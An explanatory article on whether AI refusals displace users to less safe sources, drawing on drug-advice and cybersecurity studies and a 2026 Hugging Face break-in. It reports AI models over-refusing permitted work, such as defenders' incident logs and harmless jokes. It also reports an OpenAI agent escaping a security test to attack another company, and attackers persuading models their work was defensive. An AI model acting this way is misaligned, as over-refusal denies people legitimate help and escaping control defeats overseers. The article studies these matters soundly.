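# User displacement to less safe information sources after AI refusals

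## What does it mean for a refusal to displace someone?

A refusal is a reply in which an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, declines all or part of a request on safety or policy grounds. For example, the assistant may decline to tell someone how much of a drug to take, how to hurt themselves or how to break into a computer. A refusal displaces someone if it causes them to take their question to another source, and the displacement share is the fraction of refused people who do this. Critics of refusals argue that the other source, such as a forum thread, a video or a friend who is guessing, is often worse than the assistant would have been.

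A survey on the use of AI for drug information gives some idea of how many people the argument could apply to. In April 2026, researchers at Rutgers University surveyed 995 Americans aged 18 to 29, and 321 of them, just under a third, had used AI tools to look for information about alcohol or other drugs. Of those 321, 92.8% had looked for risks and consequences, and 48.6% for facts about particular substances, such as effects or doses, according to Centrum.cz's *Na co všechno se lidé ptají umělé inteligence*, a Czech news report on the survey. About half used AI for this at least once a month, according to HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). The respondents came from an online panel, so the share may not hold for young Americans in general. The figures also include everyone who asked, whether or not an assistant refused them.

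### Why assistants refuse

OpenAI (2025) publishes its reasons in the Model Spec, a rulebook for how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition forbids detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit or could hurt people. ChatGPT may describe methamphetamine, its dangers and its legal status in general terms, but it must not give a recipe with quantities, temperatures and durations, even for historical or educational purposes.

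Stated intent can turn a harmless question into one that the assistant should refuse. A user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre gets the formula for a sphere, but gets a refusal if they say they need the number to buy enough explosive. OpenAI regards help at that point as an implicit endorsement of the plan. When a request involves self-harm, the concern is the life of the person asking. The assistant should refuse, express sympathy and offer a crisis line when someone asks for painless methods of suicide, or when someone says they have lost their job and can't pay the rent, then asks where to buy a rope.

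Computer security requests are harder to sort because attackers and defenders often need the same facts. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, mentions a penetration tester (someone who attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weak points) asking about an existing piece of malware. The stated job makes the request more credible, but Claude usually can't check it, and people with worse motives make the same claim.

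A refusal can be a bare "I can't help with that", which developers call a hard refusal, or it can include something useful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI moved from the first kind towards the second. Its o3 model had learned to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse, which made it sensitive to wording. One test prompt asked for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from 25 metres away, and o3 supplied the figures. Another asked for essentially the same information but began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", and o3 refused outright.

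For GPT-5 the company trained safe completions: replies that give the safe and useful part of an answer and withhold the dangerous part. During reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own replies, each reply earns a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A plainly dangerous reply has *s* = 0 and earns no reward, however helpful it is. A curt refusal may score 1 for safety but little for helpfulness, so the model scores better by explaining why it refused and suggesting an alternative. When asked the pyrogen question, GPT-5 withheld the numbers and referred the user to fire codes, manufacturers' data sheets and licensed pyrotechnicians. In tests on roughly 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, Yuan and colleagues found that safe-completion training made replies to ambiguous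 prompts safer and replies in general more helpful. *Helpful* here means that a grader rated the reply highly, and the scores don't measure what the user did next.

A safe completion still declines part of the request, so the person may look for that part elsewhere. It probably displaces fewer people than a hard refusal, because some people need only the safe part, but this is a guess about behaviour that the scores can't confirm. Other researchers don't change when a model refuses, only how it words the refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

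### What a refused person can do

| What the person does next | Is it displacement? |
|---|---|
| Gives up the search | No |
| Persists: asks the same assistant again, reworded or later | No |
| Asks a doctor, pharmacist or other professional | Yes, usually to a safer source |
| Uses a search engine, a forum or another mainstream assistant | Yes, to a source that may be better or worse |
| Uses an uncensored model | Yes, to a source with few or no refusals |

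An uncensored model is an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machine) that somebody has altered to rarely refuse. Jailbreak communities are online groups that share ways of getting assistants to answer what developers trained them to refuse. They are harder to place in the table because a person who tries the group's tricks on the same assistant is persisting, while one who asks the group the original question has moved.

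Every "yes" in the table applies only if the refusal caused the move. Many people habitually consult both an assistant and a forum on the same evening. They would have read the forum thread whatever the assistant replied, so counting them as displaced would inflate the displacement share.

Developers often intend displacement, so it isn't always a failure either. The crisis line in the rope example is an attempt to move the person to someone better placed to help. Anthropic wants Claude always to be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even when it can't say why, "so they can seek assistance elsewhere". The critics object to displacement towards less safe sources, and a study that counted every departure would group users who went to the pharmacist with those who went to the uncensored model.

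Giving up the search is the outcome most easily mistaken for success, because the person may still do the thing they asked about. Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans* recounts that in November 2023 Sam Nelson, an 18-year-old in California, asked ChatGPT how many grams of kratom, a plant-based drug, would produce a strong high. He explained that he didn't want to overdose and had found little about it online. ChatGPT refused and suggested a health professional, and the exchange soon ended. In a usage log, he would appear to have dropped the question. But he already meant to take the drug, and the refusal gave him no reason to change his mind beyond the suggestion to talk to somebody. Over the next 18 months, until he died of an overdose, Nelson kept asking ChatGPT about drugs, and it gradually moved from refusing to giving specific advice. This makes his case one of persistence, and the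 harm that critics and defenders of refusals both see in it came from the original assistant.

### The claim that refusals backfire

Most people who say refusals backfire start from harm reduction, a public health approach that makes a risky behaviour less dangerous without requiring people to stop it. Examples include clean syringes, strips that detect fentanyl in a drug sample, and naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. Applied to information, the approach means warning someone who is going to take a drug about combinations that could kill them.

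According to a 2026 law review essay that proposes modelling chatbots' duties on those of pharmacists, blanket refusals move the search for drug information to Reddit, TikTok and friends who know no pharmacology. In *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, an article from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon similarly call a blanket refusal to discuss drug interactions an abdication that drives patients towards less reliable sources. They also worry that it leaves people with no guidance at all, which is a different problem because a person who finds nothing hasn't been displaced to another source.

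Neither piece opposes all refusals. The law review essay argues that assistants should decline to help anyone raise a dose or mix drugs that are dangerous together. Etkin and Joralemon want assistants to explain how to test a substance for fentanyl, which they distinguish from explaining how to make methamphetamine. They criticize assistants that treat both questions alike, but acknowledge that chatbots increasingly give substantive answers about drugs.

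The claim sounds like a single observation, but it needs three things to be true:

1. People move to another source because of the refusal.
2. The new source is less safe for them than the assistant would have been.
3. The difference changes what happens to them.

Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. People may give up, keep asking until the assistant answers, or already be using the forum. They may move to a better source, such as a poison control line or a forum where experienced users correct a dangerous dose within minutes. The new source should be compared with the answer this assistant would have given, including any mistakes, rather than with ideal medical advice. Someone can also read bad advice without acting on it, or ignore a warning that both sources give. How safe a source is also depends on the reader, because a nurse can discard a wrong figure that a frightened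 teenager would follow.

The law review essay acknowledges that no published study has measured how often leading chatbots refuse drug questions, where users turn after a refusal, or whether refusals lead to better or worse outcomes than answers in the style of harm reduction. The few existing studies assess only the quality of the chatbots' answers. The essay draws instead on research showing that adolescents rely on peers and social media for sensitive topics, and that people who use drugs trust harm reduction sources more than abstinence-focused ones. Those findings describe where people get information in general and don't show that a chatbot's refusal sent anyone there.

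The essay concludes that a rule requiring blanket refusals would substitute intuition for evidence. That seems right, but the confident claim that refusals displace people is also an intuition, and the same lack of evidence weakens it.

### The case for refusing

Every alternative in the table takes effort. Forum replies take time, and running an uncensored model requires a download, suitable hardware and some patience. Some people won't bother, and if what they planned depended on the answer, the refusal has prevented it. OpenAI's policy for illicit requests rests on similar reasoning, since Yuan and colleagues ask whether a reply would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". On this view, a refusal could do good even when the displacement share is high, provided that the people who give up are the ones who would have done the most damage.

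If a refusal leads someone to give up searching for information, whether they also give up the act depends on whether they need the information to do it. Making methamphetamine requires instructions, so someone who stops looking for a recipe also gives up making it, at least for now. Someone who already has two kinds of pill can take them without instructions, so a refusal to discuss the interaction removes only the warning. Much of the disagreement about refusals depends on which of these cases people have in mind. Some questions fit both cases. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks which household chemicals are dangerous when mixed. The answer helps people stay safe, but it also tells anyone who wants to cause harm what to combine.

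The assistant may itself be the more dangerous source. Unlike a web page, it can tailor its answers to the person's drugs and doses and keep answering follow-up questions. In a 2024 study of AI answers to questions from Reddit recovery forums, clinicians often rated the answers as warm and of high quality, yet some answers endorsed detoxing at home where medical supervision is essential. Brenda Curtis, a researcher at the US National Institutes of Health who co-wrote the study, told Filter that the risk is that answers that sound credible and compassionate earn trust even when they contain critical errors.

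In a broader audit in February 2025, Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues put health questions to five popular chatbots. Two experts rated 49.6% of the replies problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026). The chatbots often sounded certain and refused only twice, as The Spokesman-Review's *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds* reports. Tiller's team chose five subjects that attract misinformation, including stem cells and nutrition but not recreational drugs, and the models are now more than a year and a half old. The audit supports the point that a confident answer can mislead, but it doesn't show whether the same person would have done better on a forum.

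AI developers accept that refusing has drawbacks. Anthropic states that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe, and it asks Claude to consider how much difference its answer makes when the information is freely available. OpenAI allows its models to translate or summarise some material they would refuse to write, partly because a user who already has the text gains little from this help. Both companies therefore consider what the user could get without the assistant, which is the question that displacement raises.

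OpenAI and Anthropic also give reasons for refusing that don't depend on whether the user can find the answer elsewhere. OpenAI objects to endorsing an illicit plan whether or not the plan goes ahead, and Anthropic gives weight to whether Claude would be the direct cause of a harm or a distant one. A developer can believe that a refused user will find the answer within ten minutes and still not want its own product to supply it. Evidence about displacement, however strong, wouldn't settle whether such a refusal is right. It matters for refusals that developers defend by their effects, where the net effect depends on how many users give up, how many turn to another source, and what each group then does.

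## How often do assistants refuse, and what do users do next?

The number of users displaced by refusals depends on how often assistants refuse and what users do next. Several research teams have tested assistants on drug questions, which gives some idea of the refusal rate. Researchers know less about what users do after a refusal, and most of their evidence concerns which replies users like rather than where they go.

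### Refusal rates on drug questions

*Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models* (Choo, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in July 2025 with 12 questions about safer injecting. Most of the questions were about wheel filters, which remove particles and bacteria from a dissolved tablet before someone injects it. The researchers asked how to use one, whether it stops hepatitis C, what to do about a sore vein, and where to get a filter in Melbourne and two smaller Australian towns. They scored the replies against a 60-point checklist compiled from harm reduction services' guidance. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87%, ChatGPT-4o 77%, DeepSeek R1 Distill 22% and Llama 4 18%.

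These scores measure how complete the replies were, so 22% doesn't mean that DeepSeek refused 78% of the questions. Choo and colleagues report an outright refusal for one question, how to use a wheel filter for injecting drugs, which both DeepSeek and Llama 4 declined. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini answered all 12 questions. DeepSeek and Llama 4 mostly gave incomplete replies to the other questions, and one of DeepSeek's replies wrongly described the use of any filter as "highly discouraged". A user who believed that might inject without a filter, so the reply could do more harm than a refusal.

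The models that refused were also the worst at directing people to other sources. On the questions about where to find equipment and advice, ChatGPT-4o earned 83% of the available points, Gemini 78%, Llama 4 25% and DeepSeek 17%. DeepSeek pointed a user in Australia to North American websites. If a developer wants refusals to move people to a safer source, the assistant needs to be able to name one nearby.

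In this test, the two open-weight models refused and the two closed ones answered, contrary to the common assumption that open-weight models refuse less than the closed models behind commercial chatbots. The sample is too small to overturn that assumption. It covers one topic, and the two open-weight models are related, because DeepSeek R1 Distill is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its own R1 model. The result does show that open-weight models aren't necessarily uncensored, so someone who turns to a standard one after a refusal may be refused again.

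Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, *HRIPBench*, in which models answered almost every question. They built 2,160 questions from four harm reduction sources and put them to 11 models. About three quarters were yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is safe to drive after taking methoxetamine, a ketamine-like drug. Others asked for a number, such as a dose or how long an effect lasts, and 150 asked about the risk of mixing two drugs.

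Wang and colleagues measured how often 11 models answered questions with a valid reply in the requested format. The rate ranged from 88.5% for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 100% for GPT-4.1, and ten of the models exceeded 95%. Outright refusals were probably rarer than the remaining share, which also includes blank output, endless reasoning and replies in the wrong format. Gemma's rate was low, for instance, because it mostly returned nothing on questions that required a number.

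The two tests seem to give conflicting results for the same model. The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 that Wang and colleagues tested appears to be the one that scored 22% in the test by Choo's team, yet it gave valid replies to 97.4% of the HRIPBench questions. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues told each model its role before asking the question, and for the yes-or-no items they said that the question related to harm reduction practices. Choo's team typed questions without any such context, as a member of the public would. The questions also differ in kind, since a question about whether something is safe can be answered with a warning, but a question about how to inject calls for instructions. A high response rate on HRIPBench therefore doesn't show that an ordinary user with a practical question would get an answer.

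A valid reply can also be of little use. OpenBio-70B, a model specialised for medicine, answered every yes-or-no question, but mostly with "No", and was right only 59% of the time. For someone asking which activities are safe after taking a drug, such answers are about as useful as a refusal. The other models answered 82% to 89% of these questions correctly, but often fewer than 60% of those that required a number. Some errors were dangerous. OpenAI's o4-mini rated a mixture of opioids and ketamine as low risk under careful medical supervision, whereas the reference source lists it as dangerous because a user who passes out can inhale vomit.

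Wang and colleagues then gave the models relevant passages from the harm reduction sources along with each question. Accuracy on the yes-or-no questions rose for nine of the 11 models, but some replied less often. The response rate of Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B fell from 96.4% to 59.1%. The researchers suggest that extra text can make a model worse at following its instructions, or that descriptions of illicit activity trigger its safety training. If the second explanation is right, a user who pastes in a page from a harm reduction service to get a better answer could make a refusal more likely.

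Both teams tested models from 2025, and refusal rates go out of date quickly. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tracked refusals over time in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* and found that companies change their policies without always announcing it.

### Refusals in everyday use

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, estimated how often models refuse ordinary users, which can't be learned from prompts that researchers write to test refusals. The data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read replies from two models and vote for the better one. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand, trained a classifier that matched the hand labels 88% of the time, and ran it on both replies in 49,938 comparisons. The models refused on ethical grounds, which include safety and the law, in 2.7% of replies, and on technical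 grounds, such as having no access to today's gold price, in another 3.2%.

Most of the ethical refusals had little to do with danger. OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text for content such as violence, self-harm and illegal activity, left 70% of the prompts behind these refusals unflagged, including light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games. If someone takes a refused joke to another model, the refusal has displaced them without making anyone less safe. A displacement rate measured over all refusals would largely reflect cases like this and reveal little about people who ask about overdoses.

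Refusals are far more common among risky prompts. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, analysed chat logs from two public research collections and ranked prompts by their score on the same moderation tool. In the riskiest tenth, GPT-4 refused 11% of prompts in its March 2023 release, 42% in its November 2023 release and 26% in its January 2024 release. Llama 2 13B, an early open-weight model from Meta, refused 68% of all prompts with any appreciable risk score.

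The refusal rate also depends on who is asking. In Kireyev's sample for the November 2023 release, the share of prompts refused rose from 8.4% that month to 25.4% in March 2024. The logs all came from one fixed version of the model, so people had most likely started sending it different prompts.

### What users' votes reveal

Chatbot Arena users rarely vote for a refusal. Pasch's win rates count how often a reply beat the one beside it:

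| Type of reply | Win rate | Win rate against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | n/a |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 38% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Ordinary answers win only 36% of the time because many comparisons end in a tie. Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21, after adjusting for the models involved, the length of the replies and how closely each reply matched the topic of the prompt. Users seem to resent a refusal on ethical grounds more than being told that the model is unable to help. They were somewhat more forgiving when the request was plainly risky, as ethical refusals won 11% of the time on prompts that the moderation tool had flagged and 7% on the rest.

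These votes show that people would rather have an answer than a refusal, which is one reason to go elsewhere. They don't measure how many people would do so, although they are sometimes taken as a sign that refusals drive people away. A voter has both replies on the screen and can pick the one that answers with no extra effort. Someone who meets a refusal in ordinary use sees only the refusal, and many may not bother to look elsewhere. Voters may also have no stake in the answer, since some visit the site just to test models.

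Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, tried to estimate market shares from votes on the same website, by then called LMArena. They used a discrete-choice model, which assumes that people pick the available option they value most, so researchers can infer the value of each option from people's choices. Here users choose whether to write a safe prompt or a risky one, and which language model gives the best response, allowing for the chance of a refusal.

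A simplified version with invented numbers shows how refusals enter the choice. Suppose that model *j* gives answers of quality $q_j$ and refuses risky prompts with probability $r_j$, and that a refusal is worth nothing. The expected value of sending it a risky prompt is then

$$v_j = (1 - r_j)\,q_j$$

A proprietary model with quality 10 that refuses half of all risky prompts is worth 5 to someone with a risky prompt. An open-source model with quality 7 that refuses a tenth of them is worth 6.3. Users therefore get more value from the open-source model on risky prompts and from the proprietary model on safe ones, which neither model refuses. If a regulator made both models refuse half of all risky prompts, the open-source model's value on those prompts would drop to 3.5, and users would get more from the proprietary model there too.

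Kireyev and Vitorino's results follow this pattern. Proprietary models gave better responses and held larger market shares, but they refused more often, which let lower-quality open-source models compete for risky prompts. They conclude that a uniform moderation rule for all models could concentrate the market among proprietary developers. Choo's team saw proprietary models refuse less often than open-source ones on questions about injecting, so the ranking may depend on the topic.

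The estimates imply that strict moderation at one company can send risky prompts to another company's model, but nobody in the data actually switched models. The website supplied both replies, and the market shares are calculated from estimated preferences, assuming that people can choose freely among models and know roughly how often each one refuses. Those assumptions don't hold for a teenager who knows only ChatGPT. The estimates also leave out forums, friends and pharmacists, because voters could choose only between models.

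### What users do after a refusal

Kireyev's study of chat logs comes closer to real behaviour because it measures whether people kept writing after a refusal. A simple comparison of refused and answered users would overstate the effect of refusals, since people who send risky prompts tend to write fewer follow-ups whatever the reply.

To get around this, Kireyev relied on the randomness in assistants' replies, which means the same prompt can be refused one time and answered the next. In the logs of Vicuna 13B, an open-weight chatbot, two conversations began with an identical request for a violent speech by a gangster. Vicuna refused one and answered the other. The refused user stopped there, while the other wrote again. Such pairs form a natural experiment because chance, rather than anything about the user, determines who gets the refusal.

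The quantity that Kireyev estimated is the average effect of a refusal on the conversations that received one:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T = 1\,]$$

Kireyev estimated how refusing a user's opening request affects whether the user writes again. Nobody can observe whether a refused user would have written again after an answer, so Kireyev used a statistical model to predict the chance of this from conversations with similar prompts. For each refused conversation, Kireyev subtracted that chance from the actual outcome, counted as 1 if the user wrote again and 0 if not. For one refused request for a cartoon script, the predicted chance was 29% and the user wrote nothing more, so the difference was −0.29. Kireyev averaged these differences and corrected the result using the answered conversations that most resembled the refused ones.

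The logs came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a site where people tried out different models in 2023, and from WildChat, a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models. Kireyev treated each model on each pool of prompts as a separate sample, and 13 of the 19 samples gave a precise enough estimate. In seven of them a refusal clearly reduced the share of people who wrote again, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The table gives some of the results:

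| Model and sample | Effect of a refusal on writing again (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 release | −17.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 release | −13.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 release | −9.8 |
| GPT-4o, sample of general traffic | −7.6 |
| GPT-4o, sample enriched with risky prompts | −2.9 |
| Koala 13B | −3.1 (not clearly different from zero) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, sample enriched with risky prompts | +8.2 (not clearly different from zero) |

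When the November 2023 release answered a request, between 36% and 41% of users wrote again, so a drop of 13 points is substantial. The two GPT-4o samples come from the same version on the same site, so the gap between them shows that the effect varies with the users as well as the model.

For Koala 13B, another early open-weight chatbot, refused users were 21 points less likely to write again than answered ones, but the gap shrank to 3 points when Kireyev compared similar prompts. Almost all of the apparent effect came from the kind of prompt that Koala refused. A company that counted how many users left after a refusal, without estimating how many would have left anyway, could overstate the effect several times over.

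GPT-3.5 Turbo is the exception, because its refusals may have increased the number of people who wrote again. Most of this sample came from repeat users, and the estimated increase fell from 8.2 points to 1.9 when Kireyev compared only conversations from different users. Of the written messages that followed a refusal, 78% repeated the refused request or pushed it further. These users kept trying instead of going elsewhere. They had reason to, because another attempt at a refused request often succeeds, and when it does, they have little need for a forum or an uncensored model.

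The 3 to 17 points are neither an estimate of the displacement share nor a limit on it. The true share could be lower, because a user who stops replying may have given up the search or started a new conversation with the same assistant. Some GPT-3.5 Turbo users did start again, sending an identical prompt in a new chat, and the conversation they abandoned looks the same in the data as one whose user left the assistant.

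The true effect could also be higher than the estimate. Roughly six in ten users of the November 2023 release never wrote again after getting an answer, presumably in many cases because they had what they wanted. If one of them had asked whether two medicines were safe together, been refused and gone to Reddit, they would have sent one message either way. The estimated effect on them would be zero, even though the refusal displaced them. Someone who sends one more message to complain and then leaves would also count as having stayed.

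The logs have other limits. Kireyev warns that both sites attract enthusiasts and testers, and the users had agreed to the public release of their conversations, which may have kept away people with the most private questions. The results cover risky prompts of all kinds and don't isolate drugs, self-harm or computer security. Kireyev also couldn't measure the effect for the strictest models, where displacement may be greatest. Llama 2 13B refused so predictably that the logs held too few comparable answered prompts.

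### Does a better refusal keep people from leaving?

If people dislike refusals, better wording might reduce displacement. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how people react to different styles of reply. In the study, 480 people in the United States each rated eight replies, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Every question came with an imagined motive, so a participant who asked how to make fire without matches might play a camper or someone who wanted to destroy evidence.

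The replies came in five styles: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection to a related topic, partial compliance and a full answer. Partial compliance meant general information on the subject without details anyone could act on. Participants rated every other style below the full answer, and they rated the flat refusal lowest on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Partial compliance lowered ratings on each of the positive measures less than half as much as the flat refusal did. Ratings depended most on whether the reply shared as much as the participant had expected, and the imagined motive made almost no difference.

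These results support the move towards safe completions. Zheng and colleagues found that other developers may be training models away from partial compliance. The six reward models they examined, which score replies during training, often ranked it below every other way of declining. OpenAI's safe-completion reward, by contrast, gives little credit for a curt refusal.

Neither Zheng's study nor OpenAI's scores for safe completions show whether a better-liked reply keeps users from leaving. Zheng's participants rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to use the chatbot again, but they had no real need for the answer and nowhere else to take the question. The questions were also mild, with none about overdoses or suicide.

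Kireyev's logs offer limited evidence that people are more likely to write again after a longer refusal. For the November 2023 release of GPT-4 Turbo, refusals shorter than the median reduced the share of people who wrote again by 16.6 percentage points, while longer ones reduced it by 9.6. Pasch likewise found that longer ethical refusals won more votes than shorter ones. A refusal that gives a reason or an alternative would plausibly hold people's attention for longer, but the model may also have given longer refusals to different prompts or users. People who write again may be taking up the alternative or arguing before they leave.

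Partial compliance, the refusal style that people liked best, can leave users unaware that anything is missing. Zheng and colleagues designed it to look cooperative while staying deliberately vague, with no statement that the chatbot was withholding anything. A safe completion can instead make clear what it withholds, and someone who knows that part of the answer is missing can ask a pharmacist for it. Someone who asks about a dangerous combination of pills and gets only general remarks may assume that there is nothing more to know. They would be less likely to go to a forum, but also less likely to call a poison control line.

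## What happened when refused security staff switched models?

Chat logs show when people stopped writing after a refusal, but not where they went. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets, reported that its security staff had tried to use commercial AI models to study a break-in, run into refusals, and done the work on an open-weight model instead.

### What Hugging Face reported

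The intruder was an autonomous AI agent that moved through Hugging Face's internal systems from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI later disclosed that the agent ran on OpenAI models that had escaped from a security test. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for that test, according to *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a diary entry by the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks online attacks.

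Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agent it was, describes the investigation. The agent had left a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff first sent the log to frontier models through commercial APIs, which let a customer's software use a model on the developer's servers. The log was full of real attack commands and code for exploiting security flaws, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Staff then ran the analysis on their own servers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu). They rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the agent had touched and separated real damage from decoys, all in hours instead of the usual days.

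The company published a longer technical report on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company puts the number of recovered actions at about 17,600 and credits open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, with deciphering most of the encrypted payloads. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian IT firm noze, reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that staff found after reproducing the agent's encryption key.

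The first disclosure didn't name the models that refused. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face named them in the second disclosure as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". This wording suggests that the models did some of the work, whereas the first disclosure said only that the attempt had failed.

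Some of the coverage gave GLM-5.2 too much credit. One headline for *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) credited the model with containing the attack, and *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company used it to detect the attack. Hugging Face credits the detection to a separate monitoring system, which uses a language model it doesn't name, and describes GLM-5.2 only as a tool for analysis. On Hugging Face's account, the refusals delayed the investigation, whereas they would have put the whole company at risk if it had relied on GLM-5.2 to stop the attack.

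Hugging Face added that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing its experience with the providers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further and called for all defenders to have more powerful models without restrictions, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion because his business depends on open models.

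### Why the guardrails blocked a defender

Anthropic had probably accepted in advance that blocks like this would happen. When it re-released Fable 5 on 30 June, it said it had set its safety classifiers, small AI systems that check for harmful requests, to block some requests it knew were likely to be harmless. The trade publication The Stack quotes the company as saying that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. A log full of working attack code doesn't look safe, whoever sends it. Developers also have reason to distrust a user's explanation, since CNA reports that attackers in recent breaches had persuaded models that their work was defensive.

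AI models have also refused requests from defenders outside Hugging Face. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which participants defended computer systems. Three models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. The rate was 19.5% for a model that its developer had trained with an emphasis on safety, 10.2% for a frontier model and 6.6% for an open-source one. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", against 11.2% of requests with the same meaning but without those words. Incident responders can't avoid such words, because they need to analyse material that the attacker wrote.

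In this test, a defender who switched to the open-source model would have met fewer refusals, unlike the people who asked about safer injecting in the test by Choo's team. The open-source model still refused about one request in 15.

### Was the new source less safe?

The claim that refusals backfire depends on three conditions. Hugging Face's case best supports the first, that the refusal causes the user to switch. Staff gave the same task to another model after the first ones refused it, and the company says they switched because of the guardrails.

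Hugging Face also says that running GLM-5.2 on its own servers kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. That would be a good reason to use a local model even without refusals, but it doesn't seem to have been decisive here, because staff tried the hosted models first. Other defenders may weigh it differently, and price gives them another reason to switch. Luke James reports in Tom's Hardware that tasks in one benchmark cost an average of $31 with Fable 5 and $2.40 with GLM-5.2.

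Some malware analysts also compare the models on quality. LeMagIT's *HugginFace montre comment les garde-fous des LLM nuisent à leur utilité*, a French article on the incident, describes two who tried Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. One said K3 made his team wonder why they paid Anthropic. The other gave K3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same task and found that Claude was faster but missed a technical marker that K3 caught. If these analysts switch, refusals alone would not explain it.

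The case gives little support to the idea that refused users end up with a worse source. GLM-5.2 completed the work, and the people using it were specialists who could check its output against their own systems. The case doesn't show how that output compares with what Opus or Fable would have produced, because "hours instead of days" compares GLM-5.2 with the usual way of doing the work.

The move did carry a risk. Sherman (2026) warns in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that Chinese models could contain backdoors, flaws that someone plants in advance to exploit later. Local hosting keeps the logs away from the model's developer, but it wouldn't remove a flaw in the model, such as a tendency to overlook certain kinds of attack. Sherman doesn't report any such flaw in GLM-5.2, and he opposes a blanket ban on Chinese models partly because it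 would have left Hugging Face with only the models that refused.

Hugging Face also moved its work beyond any provider's oversight. A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, suspend accounts and correct its filters when they block the wrong people, but no outsider can do this for a model on private servers. This lack of oversight matters little when a known company is investigating its own break-in, but an attacker can download the same model. Developers also lose information about their mistakes when firms switch without telling them. Hugging Face did tell the providers what had happened.

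The refusals' final effect is less clear. Hugging Face lost some time to them but hasn't said how much. They didn't hinder the attacker, whose models OpenAI had set up to refuse less. The filter could still be justified, because it has to handle everyone who submits attack code, including people who want help using it. Hugging Face's experience shows only how the filter affected one legitimate user with unusually good alternatives.

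### Could a smaller firm have switched?

Few companies are better placed to run a large open-weight model than one whose business is hosting them. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to the news site Forkast. Hugging Face used a version that NVIDIA (2026) had compressed to about four bits per parameter, as noze reports. The parameters alone then take up roughly

$$744 \times 10^{9} \times 0.5 \text{ bytes} \approx 372 \text{ GB}$$

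That is more than ten times the memory of a top-end gaming graphics card. Commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether firms without an expensive server were "flapping in the breeze". Another replied that four "sparks", apparently NVIDIA's small desktop AI computers, would be enough. Four of them, with 128 GB of memory each, could hold the compressed model, but nobody in the thread showed how well it would run.

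A small firm could also rent the model. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found nine hosting companies offering GLM-5.2 through a single marketplace, mostly for $1.40 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $4.40 per million of output. Recent Opus models cost $5 and $25. Renting takes minutes, requires no hardware and would get the firm past the refusal. But it sends the attack data, and any passwords in it, to another company, so the firm would not gain the privacy that Hugging Face did.

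### From one refusal to a standing alternative

Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own infrastructure before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center recommended testing any commercial model on real malicious material in advance and keeping a local open-weight option. The advice from noze was to specify in the incident plan which model to use when the usual one refuses.

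This is sensible preparation, but a team that follows the advice may send its next attack log straight to the local model, without first being refused as Hugging Face's staff were. Firms that have never been refused may do the same because they read about this case. The provider would record no refusal because it would never receive the request, so the displacement share would leave these teams out even though fear of refusal drove them away.

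### The developers' answer: verified access

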